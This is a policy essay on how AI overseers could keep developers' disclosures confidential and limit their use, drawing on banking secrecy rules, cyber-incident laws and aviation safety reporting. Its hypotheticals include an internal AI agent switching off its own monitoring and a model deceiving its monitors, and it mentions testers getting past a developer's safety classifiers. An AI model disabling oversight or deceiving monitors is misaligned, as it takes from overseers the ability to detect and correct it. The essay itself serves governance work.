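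*In re Bankers Trust* (1995) shows the limits of what a supervisor can promise. Procter & Gamble had lost heavily on derivatives it bought from Bankers Trust, and in its lawsuit it requested documents about the Federal Reserve's investigation of the bank. The Federal Reserve's rules required the bank to refuse. The Sixth Circuit held that Congress had never authorized the Federal Reserve to make a company disobey a court, and it sent the case back for the judge to weigh the privilege. Part 261 now makes an exception if a federal court has ordered disclosure after the Board had a chance to object. In every other case, a person who receives a subpoena must appear and decline to answer, even if the court orders disclosure. *Bankers Trust* casts doubt on whether the Board can require someone to defy such an order.

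An AI overseer should therefore not promise that a court will never see a file. A privilege copied from banking would also leave the logs in an incident file open to discovery, because that privilege does not cover facts. If Congress wants to protect the logs too, it has to cover them expressly in the statute.

### Sharing legal advice with a supervisor

A company's most revealing documents include memos from its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege lets the company withhold them from an opponent in court, but a company that shows one to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. A confidentiality agreement rarely preserves it. Qwest, a telephone company, gave the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under written confidentiality agreements. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Denver let private plaintiffs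 obtain those documents.

Congress solved this problem for banks later that year with a provision now at 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). Suppose a bank's lawyer has written a memo about weak money-laundering controls:

1. An OCC examiner asks for the memo, and the bank hands it over as part of the examination.
2. A shareholder sues the bank, demands the memo and argues that the bank gave up its privilege by sharing it.
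3. Under section 1828(x), giving a document to a bank supervisor does not waive the privilege against anyone else. The shareholder is in the same position as if the examiner had never seen the memo.
4. The OCC can still act on what it read, because the section preserves the privilege only against others.
5. If the OCC passes the memo to another federal agency, a companion provision, 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), prevents the transfer from waiving the privilege.

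The section covers the federal banking agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, state bank supervisors and foreign banking authorities. It does not make ordinary documents privileged or settle whether a supervisor can compel a bank to hand over legal advice. Supervisors have asserted that they can, but banks' lawyers dispute this.

No such law covers CAISI or an evaluator such as METR. If a developer showed an embedded evaluator its lawyers' memo on whether California's SB 53 requires it to report an incident, any future plaintiff might be able to obtain the memo too. The developer therefore has good reason to withhold it, even from someone who can inspect its training checkpoints. A clause in the evaluator's contract cannot remove this risk, because the plaintiffs have not signed the contract.

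An overseer can still limit the damage, because the privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The agreement could require engineers to record every incident in an ordinary technical document and keep any legal advice in a separate one. This would also make it harder for a developer to hide an investigation by having lawyers run it. For the advice itself, the overseer needs Congress to pass a version of section 1828(x) that names AI overseers, including independent evaluators if the government relies on them.

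### Do supervisors learn more if they publish less?

The main theoretical defence of this secrecy is *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Prescott argues that publishing information about banks makes that information harder for supervisors to collect, even though investors want it and would otherwise have to spend money to collect it themselves. A bank with bad news already has a reason not to tell its supervisor. If the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank also has to fear the market's reaction, so it is less willing to talk just when the supervisor most needs to know.

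In a made-up example, a bank discovers a weakness, and reporting it to the supervisor would cost $3 million in repairs and extra scrutiny. If the bank hides the weakness, there is a 50% chance that examiners find it, and the bank then pays the $3 million plus a $4 million penalty. Hiding costs $3.5 million on average, so the bank reports the weakness. Now suppose the supervisor publishes what it learns, and the market's reaction costs the bank another $4 million. Reporting now costs $7 million, while hiding costs $5.5 million on average, so the bank hides the weakness. To make reporting cost less than hiding again, the supervisor would have to raise the penalty above $7 million or find about 64% of hidden weaknesses.

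Prescott also explains why the law forbids the bank, as well as the examiner, to disclose the rating. If banks could choose, those with the top rating would publish it. Investors would then assume that any bank that didn't publish was rated two or worse, so the banks rated two would publish as well, and so on down the scale until investors could identify the weakest banks by their silence. Letting banks publish voluntarily would therefore have almost the same result as making the supervisor publish.

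The argument assumes that the supervisor cannot see everything for itself and so needs the bank's help. It also assumes that the market's reaction would be costly enough to change what the bank says, and that better inspections and larger penalties would be too expensive or too difficult to make up for that change. For investors to infer a poor rating from a bank's silence, they must also know that every bank has a rating and that nobody can fake one.

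Whether an examination should be confidential also depends on its purpose. In 2009 supervisors tested whether the 19 largest US banks could survive a deeper recession, and they published the results. Prescott and Slivinski think this was right, because the test was meant to restore investors' confidence and a secret result could not do that. Similarly, an AI evaluator whose job is to tell the public whether a model is safe to release has to publish its conclusion, while one looking for early signs of trouble has more reason to keep what engineers tell it confidential.

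CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) objects that Prescott's analysis leaves out the benefits of publication, such as pressure from investors on badly run banks. Where those benefits exist, it favors publishing more and punishing untruthful bankers more heavily. Heavier punishment would work for a false figure in a report, but it is hard to punish an engineer for failing to mention a doubt. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would barely deter a frontier developer.

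Secrecy also protects supervisors who do their job badly. *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank if they had known more before it failed. The ABA Banking Journal reported that Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, wanted regulators to consider making large banks disclose significant examination findings, such as weak control systems. Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge in a footnote that publication might push supervisors to act sooner, and suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails.

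Neither side has much evidence. Prescott's case is theoretical, and nobody can know what investors would have done with information they never had. The case for secrecy in AI is strongest for engineers' unconfirmed suspicions and for technical details that an attacker or rival could use. It is weakest for the overseer's overall conclusions. A developer has no depositors who might start a run, and the people a dangerous model might harm cannot protect themselves by moving their money.

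### How the bank rules changed in 2026

By 2026 even some bank supervisors had concluded that the rules were too strict. In January the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued that broad secrecy kept banks from coordinating and sharing information about risks, according to Dailey in the magazine Bank Director. In 2020 the Federal Reserve Board had already stopped requiring banks to get its approval before sharing confidential material with consultants and other contractors. The other two agencies have now proposed to go further.

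FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), published in June, would be the first major revision of the agency's disclosure rules in about 30 years. It would let banks share confidential information with their lawyers, majority shareholders, contractors and some potential merger partners without prior approval, if each recipient had signed a confidentiality agreement. The OCC followed in August with a similar list that also includes candidates for senior executive jobs and nonprofits that publish anonymised, aggregated data. It wrote that its current rules hinder accountability by keeping the public from understanding how it supervises banks.

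The OCC would also make three changes to the promise itself:

- It would claim ownership of confidential information only while it holds the information or restricts its further disclosure. Its current rule claims ownership of all of it.
- It would generally release records that are 25 or more years old on request, unless an exemption applies and there is good cause to withhold them, such as personal data.
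- It would drop a warning that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime, because the warning made banks afraid even to ask for permission. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* points out that the FDIC proposal has no such change.

Comments on the two proposals closed on August 31 and October 5, and the old rules remain in force until the agencies adopt new ones.

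The agencies tightened their security while relaxing the rules on sharing. On July 16 they announced that examiners might review highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it onto government systems (FDIC, 2026). They also committed to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material data breach involving its confidential information, unless the law prevents it. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) cites as background a cyber incident at the OCC that exposed highly sensitive information. The OCC had reported the incident to Congress more than a year earlier.

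### Drafting the promise for AI

A developer's files are not all equally sensitive, so the agreement should sort them into classes. Charnock and colleagues would give trusted third parties, but not the public, details of which training pipelines internal models work in and how much autonomy they have. Bank examiners give extra protection to network diagrams and detailed penetration-test results, among other things, as Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of 'highly sensitive' exam materials* (2026) explains. A workable scheme for AI might look like this:

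| Class | Examples | Who may see it | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The overseer's conclusions; a general description of how the developer uses internal models | The public, once the parties have completed the agreed publication steps | Public |
| Confidential | Incident files, interview notes, details of internal models' autonomy | Overseer staff assigned to the work; other agencies only after written approval | The overseer's secure systems |
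| Highly sensitive | Monitoring set-up, unfixed vulnerabilities, training methods that a rival could copy | A short list of named people | The developer's premises or computers, with no copies |
| Legal advice | Lawyers' memos about an incident | Nobody outside, until a statute preserves the privilege | The developer's legal department |

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read some of the highly sensitive material, on site and under stricter nondisclosure terms. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that outsiders are not allowed to read, although the summary would be only as reliable as the system.

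Someone also has to decide which class a file belongs in. Under the July statement, bank managers flag what they consider highly sensitive and the agencies decide whether extra precautions apply, but the examiners keep their access. An AI agreement should work the same way, so that a label changes where the overseer reads a file without blocking access to it. An independent evaluator cannot impose its decision on a developer, so its contract should name someone to settle disputes within a few days and let the evaluator report publicly that the developer refused access.

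Other agencies will also ask for files. The Federal Reserve may share confidential information with other US bank supervisors for a legitimate supervisory purpose, and Part 261 does not require it to tell the bank first. Most other agencies, including law enforcement, must explain in writing what they want, why they cannot get it elsewhere and what legal purpose it serves, and must promise not to pass it on. An AI overseer should require this explanation and promise from every agency, because a developer cannot easily guess which ones might be interested in its models. It should also notify the developer before sending anything, unless the law forbids that.

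Overseers need to take more care when sharing confidential information with foreign partners. The OCC would let banks share it only with contractors incorporated in the United States, partly because confidentiality agreements are harder to enforce abroad. If CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute want to discuss a developer, they could exchange conclusions and ask the developer to give the underlying files to each of them directly. Each would then hold the files under its own confidentiality promise and its own country's law.

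How long secrecy should last depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. The OCC chose 25 years because by then most of the staff involved have left, the criticisms no longer apply and competitors learn nothing useful. Information about AI goes out of date sooner, but at different rates. A description of a monitoring gap may be harmless a year after the developer closes it, while a training method could stay valuable for longer. Five years is a reasonable default. Overseers should extend it if the developer can show that a particular file is still sensitive, and they should keep personal data secret indefinitely.

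An independent evaluator can promise to return or destroy files when its work ends. The OCC proposal would require the same promise from contractors, potential merger partners and others who must sign a confidentiality agreement before a bank shows them confidential information. But an evaluator may need evidence later if someone disputes its report, so the developer should keep a sealed copy for an agreed period. A US agency cannot simply promise to delete files, because federal law makes it keep official records until an approved schedule allows disposal. It can avoid holding highly sensitive files by reading them on the developer's computers, though its own notes will still be government records.

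If a court demands a file, the overseer should tell the developer within two working days and before handing anything over, unless the law forbids notice. It should inform the court of the confidentiality terms, give the developer time to object, and ask for a protective order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it. If the court still orders disclosure, the overseer should release only what the order covers.

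The bank rules offer less help on what should happen after a leak. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that a formal rule requires banks to report a serious breach to their regulators within 36 hours, but the regulators' own 72-hour promise appears in a memo that nobody can enforce. An AI overseer should put its deadline for reporting leaks in the agreement and commit to telling the developer which files leaked and how.

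The OCC proposal has one useful provision. It would require banks and outsiders to sign confidentiality agreements that name the OCC as a beneficiary, so that the OCC can sue over a breach even though it has not signed. An AI overseer that passes files to someone else could give the developer the same right in its agreement with the recipient. Suing the overseer itself is harder if it is a government agency. The developer should therefore also have the right to stop sending files to the overseer's systems after a leak, and to offer access only on the developer's premises until an independent security review confirms that the overseer has fixed the fault.

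## Limiting what the information may be used for

An agency can keep a developer's file secret and still use it against the developer. Suppose an incident file shows that an internal AI agent switched off part of its own monitoring. Nobody outside the government reads the file, but the agency that received it fines the developer, a second agency opens an investigation, and a purchasing office turns down the developer's bid. None of them has broken a promise of confidentiality. Bank supervisors, for example, deliberately base enforcement actions on their confidential examination reports.

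A developer that fears these consequences needs a use limitation, which can contain up to five promises:

- No enforcement use. The overseer will not base a fine, a licence decision or another sanction against the developer on the information.
- No use in lawsuits. Neither the government nor a private plaintiff may use it as evidence against the developer.
- No use in procurement or industrial policy. Officials will not consult it when they choose whose models to buy, negotiate a price, or hand out subsidies and export licences.
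- No transfer to rivals. The overseer will not give it to a competing developer or draw on it while working for one.
- No reuse by another agency. Any agency that receives the information may use it only for the purpose for which the developer gave it.

An overseer can promise only what it controls. An independent evaluator has no power to fine anyone, so its most valuable promise is not to use the information to help the developer's rivals. An agency can promise not to use the information in its own enforcement, but only a legislature can bind courts and other agencies.

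### What the 2015 cyber law allows and forbids

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to give the government, and each other, technical details of cyberattacks and of defences against them. Sharing is voluntary. The text in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* contains an unusually complete use limitation. Suppose a developer tells the government how intruders tried to copy its model weights:

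1. Permitted uses. Federal officials may use the details "solely" for listed purposes. These are cybersecurity, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protecting children, and pursuing certain crimes such as espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Act forbids every other use.
2. Regulation. No federal, state, tribal or local government may use the details to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement.
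3. New rules. Officials may let the details inform cybersecurity regulations. If five companies report the same weakness, a regulator with authority over cybersecurity can require the whole industry to fix it, but it cannot use the reports to fine those five.
4. Lawsuits. Courts must dismiss a suit over the sharing itself, and sharing does not waive legal privilege. Customers can still sue over the break-in.
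5. Other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security passes the details to several other departments, including Defense and Justice. The limits bind all of them.
6. Other sources. Officials may use the same facts if they lawfully arrive by another route, govinfo's text adds, and the Act leaves other reporting duties in place.

The closed list is the part most worth copying. It rules out any use it does not permit, including purchasing decisions, so it does not have to anticipate every misuse. It also covers a weakness in the ban on regulation. A regulator could argue that a company breaking a rule is not engaged in a "lawful" activity, so the ban does not apply, but a federal regulator would still have to fit its enforcement action into one of the permitted purposes.

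That defence depends on how narrowly the agreement defines the purposes. An AI overseer that allowed itself any use "for AI safety" would have promised very little, because it could describe almost any penalty against a developer as serving safety. The agreement should name narrower purposes, such as finding faults in monitoring, checking repairs and warning others about a specific danger.

The Act encourages rivals to share threat details by exempting these exchanges from antitrust law, though the company that shares the details can attach restrictions that private recipients must respect. An AI overseer could likewise warn other developers about an attack without passing on the training methods of the company that reported it.

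Developers cannot count on the Act to cover most of what an AI overseer wants to see. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads an association through which companies share threat intelligence, thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that Congress should add matters such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Act probably already covers attempted theft of a model's weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that deceives its own developer.

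### How the 2022 law treats required reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Because reporting will be compulsory, Congress had to decide how far a report could be used against the company that filed it.

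CIRCIA also has a closed list of permitted uses, much like the 2015 Act's. Its ban on regulatory use is narrower because it covers only information about an incident that governments obtained "solely" through the company's report, according to the text on govinfo. For example, if a power company reports a break-in, the state utility regulator cannot fine it based on the report, but can act on a customer's complaint about the same break-in.

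The ban also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by filing with the cybersecurity agency. AI developers that answer to California, New York and the European Union would like to write one report instead of three, but if they are allowed to do so under similar terms, they may give up this protection.

CIRCIA bars anyone from obtaining the report through discovery or using it as evidence, and the same rule covers any draft or message that the company created solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still obtain logs that the company wrote for its own purposes. This division is sensible because a company could otherwise keep its worst records out of court by attaching them to a report.

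The protection for drafts and copies needs to be explicit. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own copies of its census forms, even though the law forbade the Census Bureau to release the originals. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year.

Companies that resist reporting get less protection. If the agency has to subpoena a company, it may pass the answers to the attorney general when they suggest grounds for enforcement or prosecution, according to the statutory text on the legal site Counsel Stack. An AI overseer could similarly give full protection to information a developer volunteers and less to information the overseer has to compel.

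None of the reporting duties were in force by late 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on November 10 that the final rule was still under White House review, more than a year after its statutory deadline. Until it takes effect, companies can report voluntarily under an older programme for critical infrastructure information. The 2002 law governing that programme bars direct use of the information in civil lawsuits if the company submitted it in good faith.

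### What an expiring promise is worth

CIRCIA has no expiry date, but Congress gave the 2015 Act ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reports that a funding bill restored it on November 12. It lapsed again at the end of January, and Inside Privacy later reported that another funding bill extended it on February 3 to September 30, 2026. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a third funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11.

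Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to the protections themselves. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused a long extension unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension through the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the bill included the extension but the Senate version did not.

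The Act's limits continue to apply to anything a company shared before a lapse, a reading that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) confirmed when the first lapse began. A company that shared an attack report on September 29, 2025 therefore kept its protection, while one that waited until October 2 could not rely on the Act. One Senate bill would have covered the gap retroactively.

Opinions differ on how much the first lapse hurt information sharing. A senior official at the cybersecurity agency said that October that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025), though the agency had an obvious interest in saying so. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that sharing did not collapse but argues that uncertainty slowed it. A security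 chief at the health sector's information-sharing body saw less willingness to tell the government about threats, and a software trade association reported that lawyers were joining more of the discussions.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. These are only a few people's impressions. If Daniel is right, AI developers should worry more than banks or power companies do, because most developers have only just begun to give overseers access. Companies with ten years of working relationships can keep sharing through a lapse out of habit.

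A promise that expires can still fully protect files handed over before the deadline, but it gives little assurance to an engineer whose investigation will finish afterwards. An AI statute should protect past disclosures indefinitely, even if the programme itself needs renewal. A contract with an independent evaluator should likewise state that its limits on use continue after the work ends. If protection for new disclosures lapses, the developer should be free to pause voluntary sharing without breaching the agreement.

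### Flight data, the closest match to a developer's logs

Incident laws deal with events that someone has already recognised as serious, but a developer's monitoring systems record what internal models do all day, most of it harmless. Airlines collect similar data from routine flights under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes and use software to search it for events such as an approach flown too fast. Fining airlines for every small violation would give them a reason to record less.

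A 2001 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, 14 CFR 13.401, limits how the agency may use airlines' flight data. To get the rule's protection, an airline needs the FAA's approval for a plan covering which data it will collect, how it will correct the problems it finds, and how it will give the FAA both aggregate data (summary statistics on types of event across many flights) and information about the corrections. In return, the FAA promises not to use the aggregate data or the underlying recordings in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

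Suppose an airline flies 100,000 approaches each quarter, and the share that its software flags as unstable rises from 1.5% to 3%. The FAA can see the rise and ask about it. The airline might find that most of the extra 1,500 cases come from one airport where controllers turn aircraft towards the runway too late, and the FAA could then change the procedure for every airline. But the FAA could not use the recording of a single flight to penalise the airline because the crew broke a speed limit. It could penalise the airline if an inspector in the cockpit had seen the violation, since the rule restricts only the use of the data. If the airline ignored the problem, the FAA could also withdraw its approval of the programme.

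FAA guidance also has airlines remove crew names from the recordings. Only a gatekeeper, usually from the pilots' union, can connect a flight with its crew. (Pilots who report their own mistakes have separate protections.)

Rule 13.401 limits how the information may be used. A companion set of rules, 14 CFR Part 193, lets the FAA keep voluntarily provided safety information from the public if disclosure would discourage companies from providing it and withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The FAA designated FOQA data as protected in 2003. It may still publish summaries that don't identify anyone, and it may disclose information to correct a safety problem that would otherwise continue.

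The two rules leave some gaps. Part 193 is mainly about disclosure and 13.401 binds only the FAA, so neither strongly restricts how another agency that lawfully receives the data may use it. Part 193 also doesn't protect an airline's own copies from plaintiffs. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for pilots' voluntary safety reports that the airline held.

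An AI developer could make a similar bargain over its monitoring logs. Each month it would tell the overseer:

- how many actions by internal agents its systems had monitored;
- how many alerts of each type they had raised per million actions;
- what share of the alerts a person had reviewed within a day;
- which faults it had found and what it had done about them.

The overseer could use these figures to demand repairs, compare one month with the next and propose new standards. It could base a penalty on the figures or the logs behind them only if the violation was deliberate.

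The aviation rule would need three changes. The FAA can usually work with rates because it has learned from decades of accidents which events matter. An AI overseer has no such history and may learn more from one strange log than from a year of averages, so its staff should also be able to read individual logs on the developer's computers. The treatment of industry-wide statistics would also need to change, because with only a handful of frontier developers, an "anonymous" total may reveal whose models misbehaved. Finally, the agreement should define "deliberate" so that the exception depends on what people did, since a model may deliberately deceive its monitors without anyone at the company intending it.

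### Knowledge that officials cannot unlearn

An official who has read about the agent that switched off its monitoring in March will remember it. Six months later, a colleague in enforcement could ask the developer for all its monitoring records from March without mentioning the file, and those records would be enough to prove the violation.

In 1992 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about Spanish banks. The European Commission had collected information under competition law, and the court held that national authorities could not use it as evidence in their own cases. But the court did not expect them to suffer "acute amnesia", so they could take the information into account when deciding whether to open an investigation.

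That ruling makes sense for regulators who need to catch cartels, but it would do little to reassure an AI developer, because an investigator who knows where to look can usually find fresh evidence. The proposed CIRCIA rule is stricter because it would also restrict the use of a report as the basis for a regulatory investigation, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies*. An overseer that wants candour should promise this too, and it needs a way to prove that it has kept the promise.

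| Remedy | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Staff who receive disclosures have no part in enforcement or purchasing, and use separate files and managers | A small agency may have too few AI experts for two teams, and a hint in conversation leaves no trace |
| Independent-source rule | The agency may act on a fact only if it also learned it elsewhere | Someone who has read the file knows where to find a second source |
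| Burden of proof on the agency | If a case overlaps with a disclosure, the agency must show where its evidence came from | Poor records can sink a justified case |

American criminal law enforces limits on the use of compelled testimony by placing a heavy burden of proof on prosecutors. They may compel a witness to testify if they give up any use of the testimony against the witness, including as a lead to other evidence. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who later charge the witness must prove that all their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony.

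Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on these terms in 1987. Prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided the televised hearings. An appeals court still set aside his convictions because trial witnesses might have drawn on what they had heard him say. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), an appeals court threw out the convictions of two London traders because a key witness had read testimony that a British regulator had compelled them to give. In both cases the problem was what witnesses had heard or read, so separate teams of officials would not have been enough.

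Companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so a developer gets this kind of protection only if a statute or agreement provides it. Copying *Kastigar* in full would be a mistake, because a developer that expected an investigation could put every embarrassing record into the disclosure channel and then argue that the overseer had learned everything there. CIRCIA has a milder problem, since its ban on regulatory use does not specify who must prove where the information came from.

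A workable compromise would put the burden on the agency but let it meet that burden with ordinary records:

1. Before accepting a sensitive file, the intake team asks a neutral official, such as the agency's inspector general, to take a dated copy of any evidence that enforcement staff already hold on the developer.
2. The intake team logs everyone who reads the file.
3. If the agency later brings an overlapping case, it must show that its decision to investigate, as well as its main evidence, more likely than not came from somewhere else.
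4. The mere fact that a witness has seen the file does not end the case.

This would still let violations go unpunished if nobody would have discovered them without the developer's help. But the overseer would probably not have known about them without the promise, and it could still insist on repairs.

### Governments that both test and buy

Governments also buy AI models, sometimes through the same departments that help to test them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That office had been a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group involved in CAISI's testing. Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology department, which has also explored using developers' models in public services.

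A dispute in early 2026 showed how badly relations between a developer and its government customer can break down. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

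The dispute was about contract terms, not test results, so it is not an example of a broken use limitation. But government testers had found ways around Anthropic's safety classifiers, and a department that wanted to portray a supplier as a security risk could use such results. A developer that might refuse a government contract therefore has reason to ask, before testing begins, whether purchasing officials will see the findings.

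The 2015 cyber law offers two partial precedents. First, it lets the president designate a second agency, other than the Defense Department, to collect threat details from companies. The department, which includes the National Security Agency, still receives the details afterwards, subject to the Act's limits on use. Second, the Act gives agencies no authority to make a federal contract depend on sharing threat details. But it leaves in place any such authority they have under other laws, so an AI statute should forbid the practice outright.

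A serious objection to keeping test results from buyers is that the army could buy a model that another part of the government knows to be unreliable. Procurement law may even conflict with a promise to withhold the results. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, has held that some information about a bidder's past performance is "too close at hand" for evaluators to ignore. An official who had read a developer's file and then judged its bid might be unable to follow that principle without breaking the promise.

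The best answer is to keep that official off the purchasing panel and let the purchasing office get the information separately. The office can demand the same safety evidence from every bidder, or run its own tests under rules they all know in advance. If it needs the testing institute's opinion, the institute can report whether the model meets a stated requirement, without sending the underlying file. The developer should see that report before the decision and be able to correct it.

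## Protecting individuals who report: the aviation model

Limits on use protect the developer as a company, but the person who knows that a monitoring system has been missing alerts is usually an engineer, who may have caused the fault and could lose their job. American aviation has decades of experience persuading people in that position to speak up. Its main programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, many of them from people describing their own mistakes.

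### How NASA came to handle the reports

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The plane descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

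The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting programme that it ran itself. Under the terms of its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But it promised anonymity only to people who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

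Few people took up the offer. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near misses. People who had supplied information for that study believed the FAA had manipulated some of it and left some out. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme, so the FAA asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA does aeronautical research and has no power to discipline pilots. It started on April 15, 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

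Eisenbraun links this rise to the waiver of penalties. But the FAA had already offered a very similar waiver when it ran the programme itself, so the rise is better evidence that changing who ran the programme mattered. The comparison isn't clean, because aviation organisations also agreed to recommend the new version to their members.

The custodian mattered because a pilot who reported to the FAA had to trust one part of the agency not to tell another. The FAA also ran air traffic control, so it had a stake in any report that criticised its controllers or procedures. NASA could not impose penalties and had no controllers to defend, although it depended on the FAA for most of the programme's funding.

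People also trusted NASA with their names, so its analysts could phone them with follow-up questions, which an anonymous hotline would not allow. In the first three months NASA received 1,464 reports, and about 99% of the reporters gave enough detail to be contacted, according to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, found human error in more than 70% of the reports NASA received over nineteen years, and most reporters were frank about their own part in it.

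### What happens to one report

Suppose a co-pilot mishears a clearance and descends 1,000 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. The current circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens next:

1. Filing. The co-pilot sends NASA a form, online or by post. To qualify for a waiver, they must do this within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.
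2. Screening. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it described a crime, NASA would send it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the co-pilot's name attached. A report of an accident would go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.
3. Warning others. If the wording of the clearance was confusing, NASA can alert the FAA without identifying the co-pilot.
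4. Questions. An analyst may phone the co-pilot to clarify what happened.
5. De-identification. NASA deletes the names of people and companies, along with anything else that might identify them, and later destroys the original report.
6. Receipt. The co-pilot's name and address are on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy, so the co-pilot needs to keep it as proof of filing.
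7. Publication. Some reports go into a public database. The FAA's *Business Rules* put the share at less than 20%.

Two promises protect the co-pilot. Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use the report "(or information derived therefrom) in any enforcement action", except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for anything that might reveal who was involved. According to the circular, NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

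The second promise is the waiver, which matters if the FAA learns of the descent in some other way, perhaps from radar. The circular says that "neither a civil penalty nor certificate suspension will be imposed" if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It "did not involve a criminal offense, accident," or conduct that shows "a lack of qualification or competency".
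- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation "for a period of 5 years prior to the date of occurrence".
- The person "proves that, within 10 days after the violation" or of learning about it, they sent NASA a written report.

The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still investigate and record a violation. If the FAA would normally suspend the co-pilot's licence for 60 days, the co-pilot avoids the suspension by producing the stamped strip. The recorded violation rules out a second waiver if they commit another violation within five years. They can still report that later violation to NASA, and the FAA may not use the report against them.

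The exclusions also differ between the two promises:

| What the report describes | Does NASA keep the reporter's identity from the FAA? | Can the reporter get a waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | Yes | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No |
| A violation that shows a lack of competence | Yes | No |
| An accident | No | No |
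| A crime | No | No |

A pilot who deliberately broke a rule can therefore still tell NASA about it in confidence. This is sensible because the FAA loses no evidence it would otherwise have had, and NASA may learn why pilots break the rule.

A federal appeals court interpreted "inadvertent" narrowly in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), which involved an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport. The court said that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table does not, even if they never meant it to fall. By the same reasoning, a pilot who misreads an instrument can get a waiver, but one who chooses not to look at it cannot. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, later denied a waiver to someone whose conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, according to Shackelford's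 *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*.

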